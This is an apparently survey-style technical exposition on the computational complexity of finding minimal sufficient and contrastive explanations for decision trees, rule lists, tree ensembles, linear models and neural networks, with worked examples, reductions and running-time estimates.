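1. A is a correct run. An AND gate is in A exactly when all the gates that feed it are in A, an OR gate exactly when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate exactly when the gate that feeds it is not.
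2. A agrees with the given input on S. For each feature in S, the input gate is in A exactly when the given input has the value 1 there.
3. For every set A that meets the first two requirements, the output gate has the same value as on the given input.

The formula refers to "every AND gate" instead of naming each gate, so its length does not depend on the number of features. The given input is represented only by a label on the input gates that have the value 1.

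For a contrastive explanation, the formula holds if some correct run starts from the input with the features in S flipped and ends with a different output. This formula needs only existential quantifiers, whereas the formula for a sufficient reason also needs universal ones. Global explanations use two sets in place of S, one for features fixed at 0 and one for features fixed at 1.

Ordyniak and colleagues then apply an algorithm that Benjamin Bergougnoux, Jan Dreier and Lars Jaffke published in 2023. Given a graph and a formula with an unspecified set S, the algorithm finds a smallest S that makes the formula true. It is FPT in the rank-width plus the length of the formula. The length is constant here, so only the rank-width needs a bound, which L or m provides. The logic also allows statements about the size of a set, so the method works for majority votes.

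Courcelle's theorem is an older result of the same kind for treewidth. It would also cover single trees and lists, because their circuits have small treewidth. *Parameterized Complexity Of Representing Models Of MSO Formulas* (2026) bounds the size of decision diagrams that represent all solutions of a formula in a closely related logic. For the formula above, one such diagram would represent every sufficient reason of an input.

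### Why the general algorithm is impractical

The theorem gives no explicit running time, and general algorithms for this logic are extremely slow. They work through the decomposition from its ends inwards and store a summary of all partial solutions for each group of gates. If a cut has rank 3, the gates on one side fall into at most eight kinds. In a partial run, each kind either contains a gate with value 1 or does not, so there are up to 2^8 = 256 patterns.

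To find a contrastive explanation, an algorithm only has to check whether some run with a suitable pattern exists. To find a sufficient reason, it has to record which of the 256 patterns can occur among all the completions, and there are 2^256 (about 10^77) possible sets of patterns. Each further alternation between "there exists" and "for every" can add another exponential increase.

Even simple graph problems can take a long time to solve when rank-width is the parameter. An independent set is a set of nodes no two of which are adjacent. Molter proves that, if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm finds a largest independent set in a graph of rank-width p in a running time whose exponent, as a fraction of p², shrinks toward zero at a computable rate. This lower bound does not apply directly to explanations, but it suggests the scale. For p = 6, 2^(p²) is about 69 billion. For p = 96, the published bound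 on the rank-width for a tree with five leaves of the rarer class, it has 2,775 digits.

### Direct methods for few leaves or few conditions

For a single tree, two much simpler algorithms find a minimum sufficient reason in time 2^L times a polynomial. Which one to use depends on whether the input's own class or the other class is rarer.

Suppose the other class has only L leaves. As before, each of these leaves gives a list of features, and a sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every list. An algorithm can go through the features one at a time and store, for each of the 2^L collections of lists, the smallest number of features needed to cover every list in the collection. With 1,000 features and L = 20, this takes about a billion updates.

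If the input's own class has only L leaves, the algorithm can instead guess which leaves remain reachable once the explanation is fixed.

1. Choose a non-empty set R of leaves of the input's class, and keep only the nodes on the paths from the root to these leaves.
2. Wherever only one of a node's two branches remains, fix the feature that the node tests. If the input takes the missing branch, reject R.
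3. Record the fixed features, and repeat for every other choice of R.

Every recorded set is a sufficient reason, because its completions can only reach leaves in R. A minimum sufficient reason must be among the recorded sets, because when R contains exactly the leaves that remain reachable under such a reason, the method fixes only features that belong to it. For L = 20 there are about a million choices of R.

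In the running example, the leaf that requires y = 0 and z = 1 gives {y, z}. The other class-0 leaf requires y = 1, which the input does not satisfy. Keeping both leaves would let y vary, but the node that tests x would then have only its x = 1 branch, and the input has x = 0. The method therefore returns {y, z}.

For decision sets with few conditions, the hard part is checking whether the conditions cover every completion. Inclusion-exclusion counts the completions that meet at least one condition by adding the number that meet each single condition, subtracting the number that meet both conditions in each pair, adding the number that meet all three in each triple, and so on. Each of these numbers is easy to compute. It is zero if the conditions involved contradict each other, and otherwise two to the power of the number of open features they don't mention.

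In the earlier decision set with five conditions on three features, the first three conditions each cover two inputs and the last two cover one each. No two conditions overlap, so together they cover 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 inputs, which is all of them. A check takes at most 2^m such counts, or about a million for 20 conditions. With 100 features, the deletion procedure then finds a subset-minimal sufficient reason after about 100 million counts. The same check works for decision lists if, for each rule of the other class, one counts the completions that meet its condition but none of the earlier ones.

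General-purpose solvers are another practical way to find explanations. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) encodes the problem for tree models in answer set programming, a language in which the user states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for one.

### Branching over the rules of a list

Ordyniak and colleagues also give an explicit algorithm for finding contrastive explanations of decision sets and lists, which works even when there are many rules. The problem is W[2]-hard when parameterized by the explanation size k alone. But if k is small and the conditions are short, a search can try the few ways of making each condition false.

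To change a decision, the altered input must reach a rule of the other class. The algorithm tries each such rule as a target.

1. Change the features whose current values prevent the target rule from applying.
2. If more than k features have changed, abandon this branch.
3. Look for an earlier rule that applies to the changed input. If there is none, the target rule makes the decision, so record the changed features.
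4. Otherwise, break the earlier rule by changing one of the features in its condition. Leave out features that have already changed and those that the target rule tests. Try each remaining feature in a separate branch, and return to step 2.

After trying every target, the algorithm returns the smallest set it has recorded.

The search cannot miss a smallest explanation. Suppose that changing the features in some set A makes the target rule decide the class. If the search has changed only features in A and an earlier rule still applies, that earlier rule must contain a feature in A that the search has not yet changed, because the rule no longer applies once all of A has changed. At least one branch therefore continues to change only features in A.

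In the four-rule list, rule 3 assigns class 0 to the input x = 0, y = 0, z = 1. The possible targets are rules 2 and 4, which assign class 1.

- **Target rule 2** requires x = 0 and z = 0, so z must change. Rule 1 does not apply to the new input 0, 0, 0, so the algorithm records {z}.
- **Target rule 4** has no condition, so nothing needs to change at first. Rule 3 still applies, and the search can break it by changing y or z. Changing y gives 0, 1, 1, to which none of the first three rules applies, so the algorithm records {y}. Changing z gives 0, 0, 0, to which rule 2 applies. The search can break rule 2 only by changing x, which gives 1, 0, 0 and the set {x, z}.

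The smallest sets are {y} and {z}, the same single-feature explanations as in the table of eight inputs. With k = 1, the search would have abandoned the branch that leads to {x, z}. That branch was unnecessary because reaching rule 2 already changes the decision, but the algorithm checks only whether the current target decides.

Each branching step has at most a choices and adds one feature, so there are at most a^k branches per target. The total running time is proportional to a^k times the square of the model's size. The size counts every feature in every condition, plus one for each rule. For a = 5 and k = 4, a^k is 625. A list of 100 rules with five features each has a size of about 600, so the bound is 625 × 360,000, or 225 million steps.

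Such a list can mention up to 500 different features. Trying every set of at most four features would take about 2.6 billion runs of the classifier, or about 1.6 trillion steps at up to 600 steps per run. For k = 8, the branching bound rises to about 140 billion steps and the number of sets to about 9 × 10^16.

### Why short conditions are not enough

The branching algorithm is fast only if both a and k are small. If k has no limit, the problem becomes deciding whether the classifier is constant, which is hard even when each condition tests at most three features. The proof starts with a formula of three-literal AND-clauses joined by OR and turns each clause into a condition of a decision set with default class 0. The set then returns 1 on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology (true under every assignment).

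An assignment that makes the formula false may differ from the given input in any number of features. With 100 features, the branching bound at a = 3 and k = 100 is 3^100, about 5 × 10^47, far more than the 1.3 × 10^30 possible inputs.

Three is the exact threshold for hardness, because if no condition tests more than two features, finding an input that violates every condition is a satisfiability problem with two literals per clause, which can be solved in polynomial time. For lists, it is enough to solve one such problem for each rule of the other class. Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason therefore takes polynomial time for a = 2, and so does the deletion procedure.

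For sufficient reasons, a small k does not help either, because the problem is already hard at k = 0. Users of decision sets are less affected by this than one would expect from the complexity class, because if an input meets a condition, the features in that condition are a sufficient reason on their own. A user refused by a rule with three features therefore already has an explanation of size three, and the hard problem is deciding whether a smaller one exists.

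A rule in a decision list may need extra features to block earlier rules of the other class, at most one for each such rule. In the four-rule list, rule 3 needs none because z = 1 already blocks rule 2.

Decisions for the default class are also easier to explain than the table suggests. Such an input fails every condition, and a sufficient reason must include at least one failing feature from each. This is a hitting-set problem in which every set has at most *a* features, so a branching algorithm takes *a^k* times a polynomial number of steps. For example, if the conditions are grounds for refusal, an approved applicant's shortest sufficient reason is a smallest set of features that rules out every ground.

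## Ensembles: how many members, and how large

Checking whether an explanation is a sufficient reason for a single decision tree's output takes one pass over the tree's leaves. For a majority vote among many trees, the same check is coNP-complete, because it has to rule out every combination of vote changes that would flip the majority.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares ensembles with their members for trees, linear models and ReLU networks. Its results cover plain majority votes, as in random forests, and weighted votes, as in boosted trees. Finding a smallest contrastive explanation is in P for a single tree but NP-complete for an ensemble of trees. Finding a smallest sufficient reason goes from NP-complete to complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Earlier attempts to prove the second result had a technical gap,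 which the paper closes. The increase is larger for linear models, because both problems are in P for a single model but as hard for an ensemble as they are for an ensemble of trees. Combining ReLU networks does not make either problem harder, because one can place the networks side by side and add layers that count their votes, which gives a single network of similar size.

An ensemble has two obvious parameters, the number of members and the size of each. For an ensemble of trees, let l be the number of trees and m the largest number of leaves in any one tree.

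| What stays small | Subset-minimal sufficient reason | Minimum sufficient reason | Minimum contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l | XP, co-W[1]-hard | NP-hard at l = 1 | XP, W[1]-hard |
| m | coNP-hard at constant m | second level at constant m | NP-hard at constant m |
| l and m | FPT | FPT | FPT |

### Merging a few trees into one

Ordyniak and colleagues obtain the XP results by turning the ensemble into a single equivalent tree.

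1. Start with the first tree.
2. Replace each of its leaves with a copy of the second tree, then each leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on.
3. Every path now passes through one former leaf of each original tree. Give the leaf at its end the class that most of these have.

Merging l trees of m leaves each gives a tree with at most m^l leaves, which is a million for three trees of 100 leaves. With 100 features, the deletion procedure then checks at most 100 million leaves to find a subset-minimal sufficient reason, and one pass from the leaves up to the root finds a minimum contrastive explanation. For 100 trees of 100 leaves, the bound on the merged tree is 10^200 leaves.

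The merged tree is often smaller than the bound. In the first section, three trees reproduced the running example by returning 0 when x = 1, when z = 1 and when x = y, respectively. They have two, two and four leaves, so the bound is 16. But the third tree tests x again, so half of the 16 leaves contradict the first test and can be removed. The merged tree can also stop where the first two trees agree, because the third cannot change the result there. Six leaves remain: one each for x = z = 0 and x = z = 1, and two for each of the other combinations of x and z, where the result depends on y.

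If the merging drops repeated tests in this way, the merged tree also has at most 2^n leaves for n binary features. A hundred trees on 20 features therefore merge into a tree with at most about a million leaves, however large the original trees are.

The same construction handles weighted votes. The leaf at the end of each path gets the class that wins the weighted total.

### Why few large trees still leave a hard problem

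Finding a minimum sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a single tree, so merging an ensemble into one tree does not make the problem easy. The problem is also NP-hard for larger ensembles, because adding one tree that always returns 0 and one that always returns 1 to a single tree gives an ensemble of three in which the original tree decides every vote.

A small l does remove the difficulty of checking. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of trees, one can list all subset-minimal contrastive explanations in polynomial time. An NP solver can then look for a smallest hitting set of that list.

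A shorter list is enough in practice, since only a majority of the trees has to change. Suppose three trees each have 50 leaves of the other class. The decision changes exactly when at least two of the trees reach such leaves. This gives 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 pairs of leaves, compared with a million leaves in the merged tree. Each consistent pair gives one list of features that must change, and these lists yield minimum explanations of both kinds in the same way as for a single tree. The greedy method from the section on approximation finds a sufficient reason at most about nine times the minimum size, because ln 7,500 is 8.9.

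For 100 trees of this size, the shortcut does not help enough. It has to combine leaves from at least 50 trees, which gives more than 10^84 choices.

### Explaining a vote is a clique problem

The pairs in the last example are the edges of a graph with one node for each leaf of the other class. An edge joins two leaves if they belong to different trees and do not require opposite values of any feature. If every two leaves in a set are joined, a single input can reach all of them, because any contradiction comes from two leaves requiring opposite values of the same feature. Some input therefore reverses the decision exactly when the graph has a clique whose size is more than half the number of trees. A candidate reason S is sufficient exactly when no such clique remains after deleting every leaf whose path contradicts the values fixed by S.

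Checking a sufficient reason is thus no harder than showing that a graph has no clique of a given size. Bassan and colleagues use a reduction to clique to show that the problem is co-W[1]-complete, where "co" means that the yes and no answers of a W[1] problem are swapped. They also point out that good heuristics for clique exist and could be used for explanations.

Ordyniak and colleagues prove the hardness with a reduction in the opposite direction, again from the problem of finding a clique with one node of each of k colours. The reduction creates a binary feature for each node and a tree for each pair of colours. The tree for red and green returns 1 if exactly one red and one green feature are 1 and an edge joins these two nodes. The reduction also adds trees that always return 0, one fewer than the number of pairs, so the majority vote is 1 only if every pair tree returns 1.

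The example for k = 3 has two nodes of each colour, R1, R2, G1, G2, B1 and B2, and the six edges listed in the table. The ensemble has five trees. The last two columns show the votes when the features of three nodes are 1 and all others are 0.

| Tree | Edges for which it returns 1 | R1, G1, B2 | R2, G2, B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–green | R1–G1, R2–G2 | 1 | 1 |
| red–blue | R1–B2, R2–B1 | 1 | 1 |
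| green–blue | G1–B1, G1–B2 | 1 | 0 |
| constant | none | 0 | 0 |
| constant | none | 0 | 0 |
| **Majority** | | **1** | **0** |

R1, G1 and B2 form the only clique with all three colours, so the ensemble returns 1 for this input and 0 for the other 63. Without the edge G1–B2, it would return 0 for all 64.

On the all-zeros input the decision is 0. The empty set is a sufficient reason for it exactly when the graph has no such clique, so finding sufficient reasons is co-W[1]-hard in the number of trees, even for explanations of size zero. A contrastive explanation exists exactly when there is such a clique, and the smallest then has k features. Finding one is therefore W[1]-hard even when parameterized by both the number of trees and the size of the explanation. The trees can be large, since each must encode all the edges between two colours.

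This construction uses k(k−1) − 1 trees, or 89 for k = 10, so a limit on clique algorithms only rules out exponents that grow more slowly than the square root of l. A variant with 2k − 1 trees gives a stronger limit. Each colour gets one tree, which first reads a binary code that selects a node of that colour. Each pair of non-adjacent nodes of different colours has its own feature. The tree tests the features of all such pairs that include the selected node, and returns 1 only if each feature is 0 where the tree's colour comes first in the pair and 1 where it comes second. Two selected nodes without an edge between them would need opposite values of the same feature, so all k trees can return 1 only if the selected nodes form a clique. Another k − 1 trees always return 0. If the assumed limit on clique algorithms holds, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of trees, so merging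 is the best possible up to a constant factor in the exponent.

### Many small trees

Making every tree in an ensemble tiny does not make small explanations easier to find in the worst case. Ordyniak and colleagues encode the same clique problem in trees that test at most two features each, using many trees instead of large ones.

Let the graph have N nodes and q pairs of nodes with no edge between them, including pairs of the same colour. The ensemble contains:

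- for each of the q pairs, N copies of a tree that returns 0 if both nodes have the value 1, and 1 otherwise;
- for each node, one tree that returns the node's value;
- Nq − N + 2k − 1 trees that always return 0.

There are 2Nq + 2k − 1 trees, so a majority needs Nq + k votes. If the nodes with value 1 form a clique, all the pair trees return 1, which gives Nq votes, and the remaining k votes must come from k different nodes. If two of the nodes with value 1 have no edge between them, N pair trees return 0 instead. Even if all N node trees return 1, the total is then at most Nq, which is below the majority.

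In the graph with six nodes and six edges, nine of the 15 pairs have no edge, so Nq is 54. The ensemble has 113 trees and needs 57 votes:

| Features with value 1 | Votes from pair trees | Votes from node trees | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54 | 0 | 54 | 0 |
| R1, G1 | 54 | 2 | 56 | 0 |
| R1, G1, B2 | 54 | 3 | 57 | 1 |
| R2, G2, B1 | 48 | 3 | 51 | 0 |
| all six | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

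The number of trees grows roughly with the cube of the number of nodes, while each tree's size stays fixed. This construction proves the hardness results for trees with at most two tests in the section on explanation size. Bassan and colleagues extend these results to finding minimum sufficient reasons, which remains complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and to ensembles of small linear models and small networks. They conclude that the difficulty comes from aggregating the members, not from their size.

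With binary features, the problem becomes hard at exactly two tests per tree. A tree with one test adds one of two fixed amounts to the vote, depending on a single feature, so an ensemble of such trees is a linear model, whether or not the votes are weighted. The greedy method for perceptrons therefore finds a minimum explanation of either kind, however many trees there are.

### Few small trees

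Every explanation problem is FPT when parameterized by both l, the number of members, and m, the size of each. A binary tree with m leaves has m − 1 tests, so an ensemble of l such trees tests at most l(m − 1) features. Five trees with four leaves each test at most 15 features, and if the features are binary, the problem can be solved by running the ensemble on all 32,768 settings.

The theorem of Ordyniak and colleagues is more general, because in each tree it counts only the leaves of the class that has fewer. The 1,000-leaf loan tree from the previous section counts as only five leaves, and it may test hundreds of features. A single majority gate combines the outputs of the trees' circuits and adds only a constant amount to the logical formula. Three such loan trees need 15 AND gates. The published bound on the rank-width of their circuit is 3 × 2^15 = 98,304, whereas the row-and-column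 argument gives a bound of 16. The running time is impractical for the same reasons as before.

### Ensembles of decision sets and lists

Ensembles of decision sets and lists follow a similar pattern, except that having few members does not help with sufficient reasons, since even one set or list can be hard to check. If the number of members and the number of conditions in each are both parameters, all the problems are FPT, again with one majority gate.

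For contrastive explanations, Ordyniak and colleagues extend the branching algorithm for a single list. Some rule in each list must decide the changed input, so the algorithm tries every combination of one rule per list that gives the other class a majority, and branches as before for each. With s lists, at most r rules per list and at most *a* features per rule, the time is proportional to r^s × a^k times the square of the ensemble's size. For three lists of ten rules with three features each and k = 4, this is 1,000 × 81 × 14,400, or about 1.2 billion steps.

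The number of lists has to stay in the exponent even if each condition tests at most two features. In the clique problem with k colours, one decision set can detect every missing edge, using one condition per pair of nodes. Another k sets check that each colour has a node with value 1, and k more always return 0, so seven sets are enough for three colours.

### Two linear models are enough

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding explanations for an ensemble of linear models is hard even when the ensemble has only two members. Their short proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly a target T.

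Each number becomes the weight of a binary feature. One linear model returns 1 if the total of the selected numbers is below T, and the other returns 1 if the total is above T. For any total other than T, exactly one of them returns 1, and the paper counts a tie as 1. The ensemble returns 0 only if the total is T. (Under a strict majority rule, a third model that always returns 1 has the same effect.)

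With the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 and T = 18, the all-zeros input receives 1, and only selecting 5 and 13 reverses the decision. With T = 12, no selection reverses it, so the empty set is a sufficient reason. Deciding whether the empty set is sufficient is therefore coNP-hard, and deciding whether any contrastive explanation exists is NP-hard.

| Question | l trees | l linear models | l networks |
|---|---|---|---|
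| Is a given set a sufficient reason? | co-W[1]-complete | coNP-complete at l = 2 | coNP-complete at l = 1 |
| Is there a contrastive explanation with at most k features? | W[1]-hard, in W[P] | NP-complete at l = 2 | NP-complete at l = 1 |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-hard at l = 1 | second level at l = 5 | second level at l = 1 |

The result for five linear models starts from a version of subset sum with two alternating choices. The problem is to decide whether k numbers can be selected from a given group so that no selection from all the remaining numbers brings the total to T. In the input to explain, every feature is 1. Two of the models are those above, a third returns 1 if at least k features from the group are 1, a fourth always returns 1, and the fifth returns 1 only on the input itself. Any other input gets three votes for 1 only if at least k features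 from the group are 1 and the total differs from T. Since all features outside a sufficient reason could be 0, a sufficient reason with k features must consist entirely of features from the group. It must also prevent every completion from reaching T.

A tree with m leaves splits the inputs into m blocks, each described by the values of certain features. An algorithm can go through all combinations of blocks, one from each tree, and check feature by feature whether they are compatible. A linear model has no such short list of blocks. A tree equivalent to the earlier model, which returns 1 when at least 50 of 100 features are 1, needs at least 10^29 leaves. The path of an input with exactly 50 ones must test all 50 of them, because changing any one to 0 changes the decision, so no two of these inputs can share a leaf.

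One linear model is still easy to explain because it bounds a weighted total from only one side, and the extreme values of the total are easy to compute. Two models can bound the total from both sides and so force it to equal a single number. Knowing the extremes is not enough to decide whether a sum of given numbers can equal that number exactly.

This kind of hardness arises only when weights have many digits. If all weights are whole numbers between −10 and 10 and there are 100 features, each model's total has at most 1,001 possible values. For two models, an algorithm can process the features one by one and record which pairs of totals are possible, using about 100 million updates. If it also stores the fewest changes that lead to each pair, it finds a minimum contrastive explanation. Each further model multiplies the work by about a thousand, so for small weights the number of linear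 models affects the running time much as the number of trees does.

### Trained ensembles

Based on these results, Bassan and colleagues recommend using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones to make explanations easier to find. The merging bound supports this recommendation. With 3,000 leaves in total, the bound is 10^9 for three trees of 1,000 leaves and about 5 × 10^147 for 100 trees of 30 leaves. But the recommendation does not account for accuracy, which is the reason for using many trees, and finding a minimum sufficient reason can still be hard for a single deep tree.

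The bound is also a poor guide to how long a solver will take on a trained ensemble. In the ensembles that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2020, merging the 50 trees for only one class could produce 8^50 leaves, about 10^45. Yet on the two datasets described earlier, their method listed every explanation of an input within seconds on average. Explainers that translate tree ensembles into satisfiability or integer programming problems can succeed because a trained forest need not resemble one built from a hard graph. The worst-case theorems rule out a method that is fast on every ensemble, but they do not establish how many trained ensembles a solver can handle.

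## Depth, width and graph structure of neural networks

Combining neural networks into an ensemble does not make them harder to explain, because a single network of similar size can compute the same function. The parameters that might stay small are therefore properties of the network itself, namely the number of layers, the number of units per layer, the size of the weights and the pattern of connections. In this section, the number of layers includes the output layer, so a network with one hidden layer has two layers. The width is the largest number of units in any hidden layer.

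### One hidden layer is already hard

Barceló and colleagues build each logical operation from ReLU units. The unit for AND is in the first section. For inputs of 0 or 1, NOT x is ReLU(1 − x). The OR of n inputs is the negation of the AND of their negations, which simplifies to ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − … − xn)).

When a value has to skip a layer, a unit with weight 1 and bias 0 passes it on, so a circuit with few levels becomes a network with few layers. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for networks hold for a small, fixed number of layers.

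One hidden layer is often enough to make finding small explanations hard. The reduction from vertex cover uses one hidden unit per edge uv, ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v), which equals 1 exactly when neither u nor v is in the cover. The output unit returns 1 if these units sum to zero. Replacing edges with larger sets gives a reduction from hitting set, which shows that finding a contrastive explanation with at most k features is W[2]-hard in k for networks with one hidden layer.

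Sufficient reasons are hard at this depth too. An earlier section described a decision set with five conditions that together cover every input. As a network, it has five hidden units:

- ReLU(y − x)
- ReLU(z − y)
- ReLU(x − z)
- ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- ReLU(x + y + z − 2)

Each hidden unit equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The output unit adds these values, subtracts 1 and returns 1 if the result is at least zero. Like the decision set, this network always returns 1. The same construction converts any decision set whose conditions test at most three features into a network with weights of 1 and −1 and hidden biases between −2 and 1. Finding a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-hard even when the network has one hidden layer, the weights are tiny and k = 0.

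### A finer scale for depth

The hardness starts at one hidden layer, so classical complexity classes cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues distinguish them using a hierarchy of parameterized classes, but only for contrastive explanations.

The classes W[1], W[2] and so on can be defined by asking whether we can make a circuit output 1 by setting exactly k of its inputs to 1. The circuits for W[t] have constant depth and at most t large gates on any path, where a large gate has more than two inputs. The majority hierarchy, W(Maj)[t], uses the same question for circuits made only of majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. In these circuits, a gate counts as large unless its number of inputs stays below a fixed constant.

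For networks with 3t + 3 layers, where t is at least 1, deciding whether at most k changes can reverse a decision is hard for level t of the majority hierarchy and belongs to level 3t + 7.

| t | Layers | Hard for level | Contained in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| 10 | 33 | 10 | 37 |
| 11 | 36 | 11 | 40 |

The problem for six layers is in level 10, and the problem for 36 layers is hard for level 11. If level 11 is strictly larger than level 10, networks with six layers are therefore strictly more interpretable, when ranked by complexity, than networks with 36. These bounds do not separate networks with six layers from those with 33, because the problem for 33 layers is only known to be hard for level 10, which contains the six-layer problem. In general, the theorem separates networks with 3t + 3 layers from those with 9t + 27.

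### Where the layer counts come from

The hardness proof turns a majority circuit into a network. A path through the circuit contains at most t large gates, so it has at most t + 1 groups of small gates before, between and after them. Each group depends on a constant number of values, so one can rewrite it as an OR of ANDs, which has two levels. With one new output gate, this gives t + 2(t + 1) + 1 = 3t + 3 levels.

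The ORs and ANDs must also be majority gates. An OR of three gates takes one wire from each gate and three from an extra input that has to be 1, so if any gate outputs 1, at least four of the six wires carry 1, which is a majority. For an AND of three gates with k = 2, the proof runs three wires from each gate and adds eight dummy inputs, making 17 wires. If all three gates output 1, at least nine wires carry 1, which is a majority. If one of them outputs 0, at most eight wires carry 1: six from the other two gates and two from dummy inputs, since only two inputs besides the extra one may be set to 1.

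Two ReLU units can replace each majority gate. For a gate with five inputs, x of which are 1, the difference ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3) is 0 if x ≤ 2 and 1 if x ≥ 3. The network has as many layers as the circuit has levels.

To show membership in level 3t + 7, the proof converts networks back into majority circuits. If y is a whole number, ReLU(y) is the number of thresholds 1, 2, 3, … that y reaches, so a row of units that output only 0 or 1 can replace one ReLU unit. Rewriting the input as a list of changes and converting weighted thresholds into majority gates adds four levels in total.

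This conversion is polynomial only for a fixed number of layers and short weights. The proof classifies the problem but does not give a usable algorithm. With layers of 100 units and whole-number weights and biases up to 10, the bound in the proof is (101 × 10)^6 copies of each unit for six layers, or about 10^18, and about 10^108 for 36 layers.

### What the depth result assumes

The comparison of six layers with 36 depends on two assumptions. The first is that the levels of the majority hierarchy are all different, which nobody has proved. The second is that the number of decimal digits in each weight and bias grows at most logarithmically with the number of units. This is a mild assumption for trained networks, since a 16-bit integer weight has at most five digits.

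The theorem compares complexity classes, but the problem is not easy in practice even for shallow networks. With either six or 36 layers, the obvious algorithm tries about n^k sets of changes. One hidden layer is enough for W[2]-hardness, so neither the six-layer nor the 36-layer problem is FPT unless FPT = W[2]. Froese and colleagues found a similar rise in complexity with depth when the parameter is the number of real-valued features, again with no easy case for shallow networks.

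No such scale exists for sufficient reasons with k as the parameter. That problem is already coNP-hard at k = 0 with one hidden layer, so unless P = NP, it is outside XP even at that depth.

### How precision affects a single unit

A smallest explanation for a perceptron's decision is easy to find whatever the precision of the weights, but the difficulty of some other problems depends on that precision. Barceló and colleagues show that counting the completions of a partial input that a perceptron assigns to class 1 is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. If the weights are small whole numbers, dynamic programming over running totals gives the count in polynomial time. For multilayer networks, counting remains hard even with small weights.

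The same running totals can be used to convert a unit into a decision diagram. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih et al., 2020) studies networks of step units, which output 1 if their total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. One of its examples has weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a bias of −0.52. On binary inputs, this unit makes the same decisions as one with weights 1, 1 and −1 and a bias of −1.

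To build the diagram, we read the features in a fixed order and merge any two partial inputs that have the same total so far. This gives an ordered binary decision diagram, in which every path tests the features in the same order. With whole-number weights, its size is proportional to n × M, where n is the number of features and M is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For 100 features, weights up to 10 and a threshold of 500, this product is at most 150,000. For arbitrary weights, the bound is 2^(n/2), which is about 10^15 for 100 features. Shi and colleagues note that compiling such a unit is NP-hard in general.

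Binarized networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, need even smaller diagrams. Each unit checks whether at least r of n simple conditions hold, and *BDD4BNN* (2021) encodes this check as a diagram with on the order of r(n − r) nodes, or about 2,500 for n = 100 and r = 50.

### From units to a whole network

Shi and colleagues connect the diagrams of the units in the same way as the network connects the units, which produces a Boolean circuit. This circuit is not easy to analyse, so they convert it, gate by gate, into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the ordered diagram. Combining two such diagrams of sizes s and t takes time proportional to s × t, but a long series of combinations can still produce an exponentially large result. In practice the method handled networks with hundreds of features, whereas an earlier version that did not assume whole-number weights handled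 dozens.

One quantity they compute from the diagrams is the robustness of a decision, their term for the size of its minimum contrastive explanation. The bottom-up algorithm for decision diagrams finds it in linear time. They also average it over all possible inputs to measure the robustness of the whole network. In their case study on handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data both had very high accuracy but differed greatly in robustness.

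Limiting the width bounds the size of an ordered diagram for the whole network. Features affect the decision only through the totals of the first hidden layer, so the running totals used for two linear models also work here, with one total for each of the w units in that layer. After the last feature, running the remaining layers once on each tuple of totals gives the decision. The table shows the largest possible number of tuples for 100 binary features.

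| Units in first hidden layer | Weights 1 and −1 | Whole-number weights from −127 to 127 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 12,701 |
| 2 | 10,201 | 161 million |
| 3 | 1.03 million | 2.0 × 10^12 |
| 5 | 10.5 billion | 3.3 × 10^20 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^41 |

With three binarized units, checking a sufficient reason thus takes about 100 million updates to the table of totals and a million runs of the later layers. The number of later layers affects only the time each run takes. As before, storing the fewest changes needed to reach each tuple gives a minimum contrastive explanation. For small whole-number weights, checking a sufficient reason, finding a minimum contrastive explanation, and finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason by deletion are therefore all in XP when the parameter is the width.

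Finding a minimum sufficient reason is hard even for an ordered decision tree, so this case also relies on some features being interchangeable. Two features are interchangeable if changing either one has the same effect on every unit in the first hidden layer. With w binarized units, each effect is a list of w signs, so there are at most 2^w groups of interchangeable features. Only the number of fixed features in each group matters. For two units and 100 features in four groups of 25, this leaves 26^4 = 456,976 candidates instead of 2^100.

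If the weights are integers between −W and W, there are at most (2W + 1)^w groups. The search is polynomial when w and W are constants, but the exponent grows quickly as they increase. For two units and weights between −10 and 10, the bound is 441 groups. A network with 100 features might then have no two features in the same group, in which case grouping would not reduce the search.

### Width against depth for Shapley values

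In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove a similar contrast between width and depth for Shapley values, which explain a decision by giving each feature a score instead of selecting a subset of features. The features are fixed at their given values one at a time, while those not yet fixed are drawn from a probability distribution. A feature's Shapley value is the change in expected output when that feature is fixed, averaged over all orders.

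For binarized networks, the parameters are the width, the depth and a number R. Each unit fires if at least a certain number of its conditions hold, and R is the largest such threshold in the network.

| What stays small | Computing exact Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Depth | NP-hard with one hidden layer |
| Width | XP |
| Width and R | FPT |

The hardness proof encodes a formula made of three-literal clauses as a network with one hidden layer. The two positive results compile the network into a tensor train, a chain with one link per feature, where each link holds a matrix for every value the feature can take. An input selects one matrix from each link, and multiplying these matrices in order gives the network's output. An ordered decision diagram is a special case in which the matrices contain only zeros and ones and encode the transitions from one level of the diagram to the next.

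To build the chain, Marzouk and colleagues represent each layer as a grid of small tensors and merge the layers from last to first. The running time is R^w multiplied by a polynomial in the depth, the number of features and the number of values per feature. A small R limits what the chain must record. For a unit that fires when at least three conditions hold, the chain only has to record whether 0, 1, 2 or "3 or more" hold, however many inputs the unit has. At width w = 5, R^w is 243 for R = 3 and about 313 million for R = 50.

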